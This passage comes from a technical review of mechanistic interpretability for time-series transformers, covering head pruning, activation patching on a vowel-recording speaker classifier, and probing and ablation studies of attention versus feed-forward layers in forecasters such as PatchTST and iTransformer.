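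In TimesFM 2.5, all the removed heads were in seven middle layers, which lost about four-fifths of their heads. The MASE rose by 6.1% on average, and by 5% or more on at least 52 of the 97 test sets. In the first Toto experiment, the heads came from four layers. Removing the heads from any one of these layers could raise the error by up to 1%, and removing them from all four together raised it by 3.5%. The combined increase could have been much larger if heads in different layers had been substitutes for one another.

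For comparison, Bao and colleagues removed the same number of heads at random from the same layers of TimesFM 2.5. In the examples they show, random removal could destroy the forecast's seasonal pattern, while removal by stable rank preserved it. In some strongly seasonal series, the pattern survived even the loss of 51% of all heads. They report no MASE for random removal, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

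The best order of removal also differs between layers. In several of the most dispensable layers, removing the heads with the highest stable rank first worked better, but in others the reverse order did, and Bao and colleagues found no consistent trend with depth. They attribute this to the tilt, which depends on the tokens, so no method based only on the model's weights can account for it. A head with a wide kernel may still put most of its attention on one token if that token's vector is long enough.

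The procedure as a whole still uses data. Stable rank orders the heads within a layer, but Bao and colleagues used GIFT-Eval to choose which layers to reduce and by how much. They also measured the rise in error on GIFT-Eval, so the rise could be larger on new data.

### How close this comes to a mechanism

By themselves, stable rank and ablation only give a head a score. The attention pattern of head 10 in layer 4, together with its ablation, suggests that the head finds the earlier stretch most like the present one and passes on what followed. A description of what a head does can be used to make predictions about new inputs, which a score can't. For example, a model that forecasts by copying earlier stretches should forecast poorly on a wave that grows and then shrinks. Chronos did, although that result concerns the whole model and not this head.

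The kernel formula explains only part of the computation. It applies to every softmax attention head, sharp or diffuse, so it cannot identify the ones that copy. It shows that a head favours similar tokens, but similarity depends on vectors computed by earlier layers, which may represent the level of demand, its slope or the time of day. The formula also doesn't specify what the value vectors contain or how later layers turn them into a forecast. The claim that this head carries the copied stretch needs a more direct test, such as activation patching. If replacing the head's output with its output from a run on another series made Chronos continue that series instead, the head would be carrying the stretch itself rather than supporting the layers that do.

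## Copying activations from one input to another

Activation patching works like resample ablation, except that the experimenter chooses the other input in order to test a specific hypothesis. Suppose two histories of electricity demand differ only in the hour of last week's peak. If copying a head's activation from one run into the other moves the forecast peak, that head carries information about the hour.

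The technique comes from research on language models. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as a variant of causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for finding the intermediate steps through which a cause produces its effect.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure for language models. For the demand forecaster it would go as follows:

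1. Choose a clean input, for which the network forecasts the 18:00 peak, and a corrupted input, for which it doesn't.
2. Run the network on the clean input and save its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted input and record the forecast.
4. Run it on the corrupted input again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one. All later components then work with the copied activation.
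5. Compare the forecasts, and repeat for every component of interest.

One convenient score is the share of the difference that the patch restores:

restored(c) = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the forecast for 18:00 is 50 megawatts in the clean run, 30 in the corrupted run and 44 in the patched run, the patch restores 14 of the 20 megawatts lost in the corrupted run, or 70%.

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run is called denoising. It tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising goes the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and tests whether the network relies on the activation to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not mirror images. The toy outputs min(1, a + b) and ab show why, if a and b are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run:

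| Output | Denoising a alone | Noising a alone |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | rises from 0 to 1 | stays at 1 |
| ab | stays at 0 | falls from 1 to 0 |

Denoising finds parts that can replace each other but misses parts that only work together, and noising does the opposite. An experimenter who uses only one of them can therefore miss part of a mechanism.

Denoising also gives late components credit for earlier work. If layer 1 detects last week's peak and layer 3 only passes it on, copying layer 3's clean activation restores the forecast peak as well as copying layer 1's, because layer 3's activation already includes the result of the detection. Kim and Kim point out that this favours the FFN over attention when they patch PatchTST, since the FFN's saved output was computed from clean attention output.

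### Why series are harder to pair than sentences

Text inputs that differ in only one fact are easy to write. Heimersheim and Nanda pair a sentence about where the Colosseum is with the same sentence about the Louvre. Patching between them locates the components that process the landmark. Pairing the first sentence with its Italian translation would instead locate the components that represent the language. A patching result therefore applies only to the difference between the two inputs, and components that respond the same way to both will seem unimportant.

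Two recorded series usually differ in several ways. For example, two fortnights of electricity demand differ in level, timing and noise at nearly every hour, so a successful patch could have transferred any of these differences.

An experimenter can edit a series by hand, but the network's preprocessing may then change values the experimenter did not edit. Chronos divides each series by its mean absolute value. The series 1, 1, 1, 1 has a mean of 1 and stays the same, while 1, 1, 1, 5 has a mean of 2 and becomes 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, so raising one value changes all four tokens. Moving a peak avoids this, because 1, 1, 5, 1 and 1, 5, 1, 1 have the same mean and differ in only two tokens.

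Van Sprang and colleagues made an unusually clean pair of inputs for their concept bottleneck by shifting the time stamps and leaving the measurements unchanged. Kim and Kim corrupted their inputs by shuffling chunks of 16 time steps, which keeps every value but disrupts all the longer patterns at once. Their method is therefore better for testing whether a component contributes at all than for testing what it contributes.

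Another way to corrupt the input is to have an algorithm search for the perturbation that damages the forecast most. *Causal Tracing and Parameter Editing on Time-Series Foundation Model* (Nagabhushan, 2026) did this with TimesFM 2.5 and electricity load data. Such a perturbation can be small, which keeps the two inputs close together and aligned in time. However, patching then locates the components that the perturbation disturbs, and ordinary forecasts may depend on others.

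Copying the residual stream restored the forecast almost equally well at nearly every layer. We can learn little from this about where the forecast comes from. If the experimenter copies the whole stream at every token, all later layers receive the same input as in the clean run, so the output will be nearly the same whichever layer is copied. Copying the FFN activations was more informative, because restoration had a broad peak in the upper-middle layers.

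Nagabhushan then made a small change to the weights of a layer chosen this way. The change cut the mean squared error by a factor of 26 without affecting the model's behaviour on clean inputs. To conclude that patching had found the right place, we would also want to know how well the same edit works in layers with low patching scores.

### Repairing a misclassified vowel recording

Kalnāre and colleagues applied denoising to their classifier, which identifies the speaker in recordings of Japanese vowels. The 25 time steps pass through three convolutional layers and then three transformer layers with eight attention heads each. The network then takes the largest value of each vector entry over all time steps and computes the speaker probabilities from those maxima.

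The classifier was right on 97.57% of the 370 test recordings, which leaves only nine errors. For each experiment, Kalnāre and colleagues paired two recordings of the same speaker. The clean one had to give the true speaker a probability above 95%, and the corrupted one a probability below 50%. In the main pair, the network recognised speaker 2 in recording 33 with a probability of 100.00%, but mistook recording 44 for speaker 3 and gave speaker 2 only 10.72%. The score of a patch is the change in the true speaker's probability:

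ΔP = P(patched) − P(original)

Copying the outputs of all eight first-layer heads from recording 33 to recording 44 raised the probability by 0.89, to nearly 1. Doing the same in the second or third layer had a smaller effect. A first-layer patch has more routes to the output, since it can affect the attention in two later layers and the FFNs in all three, while a third-layer patch can affect only one FFN. But the third layer's activations already reflect the earlier layers' processing of recording 33, so it is notable that the first layer still had the largest effect.

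Patching head 6 of the first layer raised the probability by 0.68, to 0.79, more than patching any other single head (heads and time steps are numbered from 0). Kalnāre and colleagues then patched this head's output at each time step separately. About half the steps changed the probability by less than 0.01, two lowered it slightly, and steps 1, 16, 21 and 23 each raised it by more than 0.05. The 25 effects added up to 0.43, compared with 0.68 from patching the whole head.

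They also scored every combination of layer, head and time step, 600 in all, and applied the highest-scoring patches together:

| Patches applied | Probability of the true speaker |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.74 |

The sixth patch helped when applied alone but did harm when added after the first five. So even a reliable ranking of single patches does not show which set of patches works best.

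### From scores to a causal graph

Kalnāre and colleagues turned these scores into a graph with three rows of nodes, for the time steps, the attention heads and the speakers. Each patch becomes a path from a time step through a head to a speaker. The small version of the graph contains the five strongest patches:

| Time step | Layer | Head | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | First | 7 | 0.127 |
| 21 | Second | 7 | 0.087 |
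| 22 | Third | 7 | 0.081 |
| 16 | First | 6 | 0.064 |
| 17 | First | 3 | 0.062 |

A larger version includes every head whose full patch raises the probability by at least 0.10, and connects each one to every time step where its patch adds at least 0.01. The most connected time steps were 1 and 21 to 24. All eight heads in the first layer were among the ten most connected.

*Adaptation of Mechanistic Interpretability Methods to Time Series Transformers in Classification Tasks* (Kalnare, 2025), the bachelor's thesis behind the paper, shows how much the graph depends on its thresholds. The larger graph leaves out head 7 of the second layer, although the small graph includes that head's patch at step 21, the second strongest patch of all. Patching the whole head evidently adds less than 0.10.

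An arrow from step 21 to a head shows that the head's output at that step is useful, but the sound behind that output may come from elsewhere in the recording. The experiment replaced the head's output at step 21, after attention had already mixed in information from all 25 steps. Even before attention, the three convolutional layers, with filters of 5, 3 and 3 steps, combine information from nine neighbouring frames at each position.

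The graph also doesn't show how heads affect each other, so the three strongest patches might carry one signal that passes from layer to layer, or three separate signals. All three involve a head numbered 7, and Kalnare suggests that the last head of each layer may have a special role. But head numbers are arbitrary, and head 7 in one layer is no more closely connected to head 7 in the next than to any other head there.

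Path patching can distinguish these cases. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, it lets a copied activation reach only one chosen later component and leaves the input of every other component unchanged. If a patch to the first head 7 still works when only the second head 7 receives it, the signal can travel through the second one.

### A sparse circuit or many sufficient heads

Kalnāre and colleagues' own head scores cast doubt on their conclusion, drawn from the main pair, that a "sparse internal circuit" of a few heads does most of the computation. Heads 0, 4, 5, 6 and 7 of the first layer each restored the correct classification alone, with a reported probability above 0.78. Their five gains add up to at least 3.36, nearly four times the gain from patching the whole layer. In the thesis's version of the larger graph, 15 of the network's 24 heads pass the threshold.

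If any one of five heads is enough, they resemble the parts of min(1, a + b), which can replace each other. But probability has a ceiling at 1, and this could produce the same result without any duplication. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring effects on the scale of logits, the numbers that the network computes just before the softmax, because contributions to the residual stream add up more naturally there. With only the probability P of the true speaker, the closest equivalent is the log-odds:

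log-odds = ln(P / (1 − P))

Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.88, but a probability of 0.999 only to 0.9999. Recording 44 started with log-odds of −2.1, and head 6 added 3.4, raising them above 0, where the probability is 0.5. If five heads each added 3.4 independently, any one of them would therefore also restore the classification.

Noising could distinguish between the two explanations. The experimenter would copy one head's activation from recording 44 into the run on recording 33. The log-odds should hardly change if the heads are duplicates, but should fall noticeably if they contribute independently, though the probability might then still remain close to 100%.

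The choice of scale also affects what Kalnāre and colleagues say about combinations. They attribute the gap between 0.43 and 0.68 to synergy between time steps. Converting the published probabilities into log-odds gives a different result:

| Patches | Sum of separate effects (probability) | Combined effect (probability) | Sum of separate effects (log-odds) | Combined effect (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
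| Head 6, all 25 time steps | 0.43 | 0.68 | 3.6 to 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Five strongest patches | 0.42 | 0.43 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

The value for head 6 is a range because the paper plots the individual scores without giving the numbers. In both sets, the patches together change the log-odds by less than the sum of their separate effects, so their effects overlap. This is plausible because the network keeps only the largest value over time, so a second time step that supplies the same high value adds nothing. Log-odds are also an imperfect scale for this network, but switching to them removes the evidence for synergy. The drop after the sixth patch appears on both scales.

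The paper's second pair contradicts the idea of a fixed circuit more directly. The network recognised speaker 3 in recording 123 but mistook recording 114 for speaker 8, giving the true speaker a probability of 0.1849. Patching the first layer again had the largest effect, raising that probability to 0.855. The most effective head was now head 3, which added only 0.19, followed by heads 1 and 7. No single head came close to the effect of the whole layer, so the heads had to work together for this recording and did not show the apparent redundancy of the first pair.

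Two pairs are too few to say which pattern is typical. According to *PatchLens*, researchers usually sweep over many pairs, but the thesis describes only one more pair in detail, also from the vowel data.

The large first-layer effect also has a simpler possible explanation. The patch replaces much of what the network has computed about recording 44 with what it has computed about recording 33. The network may then predict speaker 2 because it is partly processing recording 33, whatever caused the error on recording 44. A useful control would copy the first layer's activations from a clean recording of speaker 5. If the network then predicts speaker 5 just as confidently, the original patch shows where the speaker's identity can be overwritten, but not where the error arose.

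### Influential time steps that may be padding

The five strongest patches in the main pair are all at step 16 or later. In the thesis's additional pair, three of the five strongest are at step 24, and the other two are at steps 17 and 23. This could mean that the network recognises speakers from the end of the vowel sequence.

Most recordings are too short to fill all 25 steps. The original recordings have between 7 and 29 frames, according to Kalnare, and Kudo, Toyama and Shimbo's *JapaneseVowels* (2014) contains 9,961 frames in 640 recordings, an average of 15.6. A typical recording of 16 frames fills steps 0 to 15, so if the padding comes at the end, steps 16 to 24 contain no speech. Whether this is also true of recordings 33 and 44 depends on their lengths, which anyone repeating the experiment should check first.

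The kind of padding matters too. Kalnāre and colleagues report filling short recordings with zeros, but the thesis used the ready-made 25-step version from aeon, a software package for time series. According to aeon's guide *Loading data with unequal length series or missing values*, that version is padded with the mean of the series plus a little random noise. If aeon computes the mean separately for each of the 12 channels, the padding contains a summary of the speaker's average sound, which could greatly help identify the speaker. A network could then rely heavily on the last steps without using the end of the utterance.

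Padding can also affect the output when its own values aren't useful. Attention can move information from the speech into the padded steps, which the network includes when it takes the maximum over time. The network might also use where the padding starts, if some speakers tend to make longer recordings.

Repeating the patches on recordings that fill all 25 steps would help distinguish these possibilities, as would retraining the classifier with a mask that excludes the padding from both attention and the final maximum. If the late steps were still influential in full-length recordings, the end of the utterance would be a much better explanation for their influence.

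### Testing what the map says

A patching map shows that certain activations can change the output for certain pairs of inputs. To show that the highlighted components form a circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend also corrupting everything outside the proposed circuit and checking whether the behaviour persists. For the vowel classifier, this would mean running recording 33 and replacing all head outputs outside the graph with outputs from recordings of other speakers. If the network still recognised speaker 2, the heads in the graph would be enough, given the rest of the network. Kalnāre and colleagues call their five patches a minimal circuit, but they added patches only in order of rank, so a smaller or better set may exist.

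Even if a set of heads passed this test, we would still not know what the heads compute. Head 6 might respond to a particular resonance of the voice, the average level of a channel or the length of the recording. Patching between two natural recordings changes all of these together. It would be more informative to pair a recording with an edited copy that differs in only one property, such as the values of a single channel at a few frames. The experimenter could then predict which speaker's probability should rise, and patch head 6 alone to test whether it carries that property.

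The map also covers only attention, because Kalnāre and colleagues did not patch the FFNs. They did train a provisional sparse autoencoder on the output of the first FFN. The graph has no nodes for FFNs, so if one turns the heads' output into the features that distinguish speaker 2 from speaker 3, its effect appears under the heads that supplied its input.

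## Attention or feed-forward network: which builds temporal features

Several experiments on forecasting transformers suggest that the FFNs contribute more than attention does, and that a forecaster can often do without attention altogether. Doubts about attention in forecasting began with a much simpler model. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, compared the transformers of the time with a single linear layer, which computes each future value as a weighted sum of the C past values:

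forecast(h) = w(h, 1) x₁ + … + w(h, C) x_C

Each forecast step has its own weights, which stay the same for every input. This model had a lower error than the transformers in every comparison, often by 20 to 50%. Zeng and colleagues also found that most of the transformers did not improve with a longer history, and some got worse.

Those transformers used single time steps as tokens. PatchTST then used patches and beat the linear model, but it was unclear whether the improvement came from the patches or the attention between them. Later forecasters such as TSMixer kept the patches, replaced attention with simpler layers and remained competitive. There is a similar doubt about forecasters built on language models. According to *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (2025), Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that the language model added very little.

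Some of these comparisons may be unfair. *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (Abdelmalak, 2025) points out that most studies give every model the same length of history, usually 96 steps, although the best length varies between models and datasets. Comparing whole models also can't show which component causes a difference, because two models usually differ in several components.

### Retraining without a component

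A more direct test is to train the same network again with one component missing. Let θ be the weights of the full trained network and θ′ the weights that training finds when component c is absent from the start. If E is the error on test data, then

ablation effect = E(θ, without c) − E(θ, with c)

retraining effect = E(θ′, without c) − E(θ, with c)

Suppose two components both detect that demand will be 10 megawatts above normal, and the trained network adds half of each output, 5 + 5 = 10. Ablating one component leaves a forecast of 5, an error of 5 megawatts. A network trained without that component gives the other one its full weight and forecasts 10, with no error. Both results are correct, because ablation measures how much one set of weights relies on the component, while retraining measures whether the task requires it, given the rest of the architecture.

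Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar values, since every layer learns from the inputs it will receive. But it produces a different network, so it cannot explain how the original one makes its forecasts. It also requires a full training run for each component. Two runs of the same network differ slightly by chance, so a small effect is hard to interpret without several random starts.

### Measuring where a property becomes readable

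Kim and Kim combined retraining and ablation with linear probes, which they used to locate the sub-layer that makes a property of the series readable. They trained one probe on the tokens at the embedding, one after the first layer's attention and one after its FFN, and took the differences:

attention's gain = accuracy after attention − accuracy at the embedding

FFN's gain = accuracy after the FFN − accuracy after attention

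They designed 15 tasks, but their main results rest on three properties of a 16-point patch: its variance, the average squared step from one point to the next, and its spectral entropy, which is high when its power is spread evenly across many frequencies and low when one frequency dominates. For each property, the probe has to predict which quartile of all patches a patch falls in, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

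One of the datasets, ETTm1, holds measurements taken every 15 minutes from a transformer on the power grid. A probe for variance was right 38.9% of the time at the embedding, 49.2% after attention and 83.7% after the FFN. Accuracy therefore rose by 10.3 percentage points after attention and by another 34.5 after the FFN.

The low accuracy at the embedding contrasts with the direction of the patch, which a probe could read there almost perfectly. Patches with only two points show why. Such a patch rises if x₂ − x₁ is positive, and this difference is a linear function of the points. Its variance is (x₂ − x₁)²/4, which is not. A linear probe would need a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b that is higher for volatile patches than for flat ones:

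| Patch | Variance | Linear score |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 1 | b − w₁ + w₂ |
| (1, −1) | 1 | b + w₁ − w₂ |
| (0, 0) | 0 | b |

The score of the flat patch is always the average of the other two, so it can't be lower than both. PatchTST's embedding doesn't help because it is linear as well. An FFN contains a nonlinear function, and even the simple function max(0, u) is enough:

max(0, x₂ − x₁) + max(0, x₁ − x₂) = |x₂ − x₁|

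This gives 2, 2 and 0 for the three patches, which a linear probe can separate easily. Attention is less suited to the task. With fixed weights, it only averages linear transformations of the tokens, so any nonlinearity has to come from how the weights change with the input.

The FFN's gain averaged 20.4 points across the three properties and eight datasets, and attention's averaged 6.4. The FFN gained more on every dataset, though only modestly more on weather data (21.5 against 16.7), and neither gained much on ETTh1, an hourly dataset (3.8 and 0.0). Nearly all of the FFNs' gain came in the first of PatchTST's three layers.

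The small nonlinear probe already had 91 to 99% accuracy at the embedding, so these gains show only when a property becomes readable by a linear model. Kim and Kim chose linear probes because PatchTST's output layer is linear, so it can use a property directly only if a linear model can read it.

A linear step can also produce a gain. Kim and Kim probed ModernTCN, a convolutional forecaster that mixes neighbouring patches in a linear step. In the first block this step added 13.8 points, probably because neighbouring values help predict a patch's variance. It then lost 14.1 points over the next two blocks, so its overall gain was about zero, while the feed-forward parts added 21.2 points in total. Some of attention's gain in PatchTST may likewise come from access to neighbouring patches.

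### Changing the token changes the result

To test the effect of patches, Kim and Kim trained PatchTST with single-point tokens and changed nothing else in the design. Since no token contained a 16-point stretch, they averaged the vectors of 16 consecutive tokens before applying the probe. The FFN's gain fell from 20.4 points to 2.3, and attention's rose from 6.4 to 10.9. With two points per token, the FFN's gain rose again to between 13.0 and 31.4 points on the four datasets they tried, though the probes then predicted properties of two points instead of 16.

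A single point has no variance, so an FFN that processes each token separately cannot compute variance until attention has brought in other points. This makes the result plausible but not inevitable. The FFN could square each value, and averaging the squares over 16 tokens would provide much of the information needed to compute the variance. It could also process several points together after attention had gathered them into one token. In practice the FFN added little, even when Kim and Kim gave the probe all 16 vectors side by side instead of their average.

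In iTransformer, where each token is the whole history of one variable, attention led by a factor of 2.5 (13.8 points against 5.5). The choice of labels may explain part of this lead, so it may not come entirely from attention finding useful relationships between variables. iTransformer rescales every variable to the same mean and variance before the embedding, but Kim and Kim computed the labels before this step because all variances would be nearly the same afterwards. Each token therefore lacks the scale that its label depends on, and some of the missing information can come only from other tokens, which attention can use but the FFN can't.

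Chen, Céspedes and Barnaghi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Transformers for Time Series Forecasting*, compared the same kinds of token but used mutual information and artificial datasets. They found that on standard benchmarks, nearly everything useful for forecasting a variable is in its own past, and other variables add little. So attention in iTransformer may make properties more readable without improving the forecast much. Chen and colleagues warn that this finding depends on the benchmarks, whose series are mostly stable and predictable from their own past.

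PatchTST and iTransformer also differ in more than their tokens. Kim and Kim gave PatchTST 336 past steps and iTransformer 96, and PatchTST processes each variable separately. The comparison between patches and single points within PatchTST is much less confounded.

### Probing, ablation and retraining side by side

Kim and Kim then removed attention from PatchTST in two ways, by ablating it in the trained network and by training the network without it. The table shows how each affected the forecast error and the total gain, which is attention's gain plus the FFN's. The datasets are in order of the amount of training data, from least to most:

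| Dataset | Attention's gain in the full network | Total gain after ablation | MSE after ablation | Total gain after retraining | MSE after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate | 0.1 | +0.9 | +11.4% | +0.8 | −2.6% |
| ETTh1 | 0.0 | +0.3 | +1.6% | +0.3 | +0.4% |
| ETTh2 | −0.6 | +1.4 | +0.3% | −0.8 | +0.5% |
| ETTm1 | 13.5 | −0.8 | +17.6% | +5.2 | +2.0% |
| ETTm2 | 0.2 | +0.7 | +11.4% | +0.3 | +0.6% |
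| Weather | 16.7 | −2.2 | +34.8% | +1.7 | +4.3% |
| Electricity | 11.3 | +3.0 | +22.5% | +5.7 | +3.1% |
| Traffic | 9.5 | +2.1 | +26.3% | +3.3 | +5.4% |
| All eight | 6.4 | +0.7 | +14.4% | +2.1 | +2.0% |

All columns except the first show changes from the full network. The bottom row compares the average MSE over all datasets, so its percentages are not the averages of the columns.

Removing attention barely changed the total gain, because the FFN made up for the loss. On the electricity data, attention had gained 11.3 points and the FFN 23.7. With attention removed and the weights unchanged, the FFN gained 38.1. The method attributes a gain to the first component that makes a property readable, and attention comes before the FFN. The network would therefore not lose attention's 6.4 points if attention were removed.

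The error nevertheless rose after ablation, so the trained network depends on attention in some way these probes don't measure. The clearest case is ETTm2, where attention gained only 0.2 points but ablating it raised the error by 11.4%. Attention may supply another property that the forecast uses, or replacing its output with zeros may have disrupted the later layers. Mean ablation would help distinguish these explanations.

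Retraining brought the increase on ETTm2 down to 0.6%. This doesn't settle which explanation is right, because retraining avoids the disruption and can also let the network learn another way to get what attention supplied. The three results are compatible because they concern different questions. The FFN can make these properties readable without attention, the network trained with attention relies on it for its forecasts, and a network trained without attention forecasts almost as well.

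Kim and Kim also ablated the FFNs. This time, the percentage increases in error are averaged over the datasets. PatchTST's error rose by 35.1% without its FFNs and by 15.7% without attention, while iTransformer's rose by 14.0% without its FFNs and by 18.5% without attention. These averages match the probing results, but some datasets don't. PatchTST relied more on attention for the electricity and traffic data, and iTransformer relied more on its FFNs for four of the eight datasets.

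With one-point tokens, probing and ablation disagree. On ETTh1, attention raised probe scores by 12.0 points and the FFN lowered them by 0.9, yet ablating the FFNs raised the forecast error by 41.4% and ablating attention raised it by only 5.8%. Ablating the FFNs also raised the error more on the other three datasets tested. One possible reason is that the probes cover only three properties of a 16-point stretch, while a forecast can depend on many others, such as the level of the series or the time since its last peak. An FFN that processes those would be important to the forecast without improving probe scores. Ablation could also exaggerate the FFNs' importance by disrupting later layers. Kim and Kim conclude that ablation can neither confirm nor refute the shift towards attention that they found by probing.

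### Why patching favours the FFN

Activation patching gives some evidence about which component matters more, though it may not settle the question. Kim and Kim shuffled the inputs, which raised the MSE on ETTh1 by 0.637. Restoring the first layer's attention removed 0.007 of that increase, and restoring its FFN removed 0.202. Restoring the FFN helped more than restoring attention on seven of the eight datasets.

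A simple case shows how strongly this comparison favours the FFN, whose clean output includes the effect of clean attention. Leaving out normalisation, a layer that receives the stream s produces

s + a + f(s + a)

where a is attention's output and f is the FFN. Suppose f squares its input, s and a are both 1 in the clean run, and both are 0 in the corrupted run. The clean layer then produces 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and the corrupted one produces 0. Restoring attention gives 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, while restoring the FFN's output gives 0 + 0 + 4 = 4. The FFN appears twice as important, but without attention its clean output would have been only 1, so three of the four units depend on attention.

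Only the amount attention recovers is therefore informative. It was at most 0.022 on the four datasets where attention's gain was near zero, and between 0.036 and 0.229 on the others. Kim and Kim take this as agreement with the probes. However, shuffling did much less damage on some datasets than on others, and the agreement largely disappears when recovery is measured as a share of the damage. Restoring attention recovered 22% of the damage on ETTm2, where its gain was near zero, and only 8% on the electricity data, where its gain was 11.3 points.

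### What the probes leave open

All three main properties suit an FFN, since each can be computed from a single patch and needs a nonlinearity. Kim and Kim acknowledge that they chose the tasks by hand to make this sort of processing visible, and that the division of roles may differ for other properties. A property that requires comparing distant patches would be a fairer test of attention.

Some tasks did involve several patches, but their results are hard to interpret. In one, the probe had to decide whether a patch resembles the next one. The FFN gained 18.5 points on this task even with attention ablated, when no information could pass between tokens. This was possible because neighbouring patches share eight of their 16 points, so each patch already contains half of the next. In another task, the probe had to decide whether a patch slopes in the same direction as the eight patches before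 it. The FFN again gained more than attention (5.8 points against 2.1), even though it cannot move information between patches.

It is also unclear whether the network uses a patch's variance, or either of the other properties, to forecast. Kim and Kim tried to erase each property from the first layer's output by training a probe, removing the directions it used, and repeating until a new probe did little better than chance. On the three datasets they rely on for this test, erasing one property removed between 33 and 94% of the 128 dimensions. The damage to the forecast, relative to the amount removed, was not consistently greater than in a control with random labels. The results therefore show what the FFN makes readable and that the trained network relies on the FFN, but they do not show that it relies on the FFN because of these properties.

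Kim and Kim did not vary the number of layers or the length of the history, and every model they studied had trained on a single dataset.

### Do transformers turn into feed-forward networks?

Liang and colleagues ran similar experiments and drew the stronger conclusion that forecasting transformers often degenerate into plain feed-forward networks. They trained PatchTST with equal attention weights and also with attention switched off. Without attention, the MSE of 96-step forecasts fell from 0.404 to 0.384 on ETTh1 and from 0.162 to 0.152 on weather data, so attention seemed to make the forecasts worse.

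The size of this benefit is doubtful. In another experiment in the same paper, ordinary PatchTST has an MSE of 0.383 on ETTh1, apparently for the same task, and Kim and Kim obtained 0.375, so the full model in the comparison may have had worse settings. Without attention, the two groups' results are close (0.384 and 0.377), so it is safer to conclude that attention makes little difference on this dataset. For iTransformer, the paper's appendix repeats the PatchTST results digit for digit, including the standard deviations, which must be a copying mistake. Kim and Kim did not retrain iTransformer without attention, so it is unclear whether that architecture needs attention.

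Disturbing the attention weights of a trained PatchTST hardly changed its error, but disturbing the FFN raised it substantially. The two disturbances are hard to compare, although Liang and colleagues describe them as identical. Noise in the attention scores only changes how the head mixes its values, and the weights still sum to one. Noise inside an FFN can push its output far outside the normal range.

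Other experiments tested whether PatchTST uses the order of its patches. A transformer normally receives a position code with each token, because attention ignores order. When Liang and colleagues set these codes to zero in a trained image classifier, its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 32.4%. When the same was done in a trained PatchTST, its MSE stayed at 0.142. PatchTST's output layer has separate weights for each patch position, so the network can still use the order there. If that is the only place it uses order, attention is mixing patches without regard to when they occurred.

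Perhaps attention goes unused only because the benchmarks don't require it. To check, Liang and colleagues built an artificial series with a pulse every 80 steps, where each pulse's height depends on the height of the previous one. A good forecaster should find the latest pulse and give it extra weight. PatchTST gave patches with pulses about the same attention as patches without them, and it often forecast the wrong height. This is better evidence of a failure than the benchmark results, because attention could have improved these forecasts and the network did not learn to use it.

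Liang and colleagues think attention fails because the linear embedding gives it no meaningful features to compare. When they froze the embedding at its random initial values, the error stayed the same on nearly every dataset. The probing results suggest this is because a random linear map from 16 numbers to 128 preserves every point of the patch, so the first FFN can still compute what it needs. But the embedding can't be the whole explanation, because learning the attention weights made almost no difference on weather data even with a nonlinear embedding. PatchTST had an MSE of 0.154 with learned weights and 0.155 with equal ones. Liang and colleagues accept in their appendix that there is a more fundamental cause, and suggest that a short patch may not contain enough information for rich features.

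### Swapping modules systematically

Each of these experiments changes one component of one model, with the other settings fixed. *CombinationTS* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead divides forecasters into five interchangeable modules and tests many combinations. The embedding module defines the tokens, and the encoder module processes them. The encoder can be a transformer or a simpler feed-forward network. It can also be left out, in which case the embedded tokens go directly to a linear output layer.

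They drew 600 settings at random, 100 for each of six datasets, with different history lengths, forecast lengths, numbers of layers, widths and learning rates. Every module faced the same settings. These are the average MSEs for three of the datasets:

| Dataset | Transformer encoder | Feed-forward encoder | No encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.510 | 0.496 | 0.439 |
| ETTm2 | 0.291 | 0.278 | 0.262 |
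| Electricity | 0.178 | 0.185 | 0.189 |

Wang and colleagues call the success of the empty encoder the "Identity Paradox" and conclude that the choice of token often matters more than the network that processes it. However, averaging over random settings puts the transformer at a disadvantage because it is more sensitive to its settings, which an engineer would tune in practice. Comparing only the best result for each encoder narrows the gap. For 96-step forecasts on ETTh1, the best MSE was 0.372 with a transformer and 0.364 without an encoder. On the electricity data, the transformer performed better by both measures.

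The empty encoder also bears on whether PatchTST needs its FFN, a question Kim and Kim left open. A network without an encoder has neither attention nor an FFN. If its embedding is linear, the whole forecaster is linear apart from the initial rescaling of the series, much like the model of Zeng and colleagues. Such a forecaster cannot compute a patch's variance as an FFN does. It still forecasts well on the ETT datasets, so those forecasts probably don't require the properties that the FFN makes readable, even though removing the FFNs from a trained PatchTST makes its error much higher.

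### More data may change the answer

The electricity result fits a pattern in the retraining experiments. In Kim and Kim's table of results, training without attention did no harm or even helped on the three datasets with the least training data, and did the most harm on the traffic data, which has the most. Liang and colleagues also found that switching off attention did some harm on the electricity and traffic data. Attention may need many examples before it learns anything useful. But the amount of data isn't the only difference, because Kim and Kim also used much narrower networks for the three smallest datasets (16 dimensions instead of 128).

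Foundation models train on far more data than any of these benchmarks contain, so the results may not apply to them. Liang and colleagues included one called Timer:

| Attention in Timer | MSE on electricity | MSE on traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 0.133 | 0.350 |
| Equal weights | 0.135 | 0.358 |
| Switched off | 0.154 | 0.394 |

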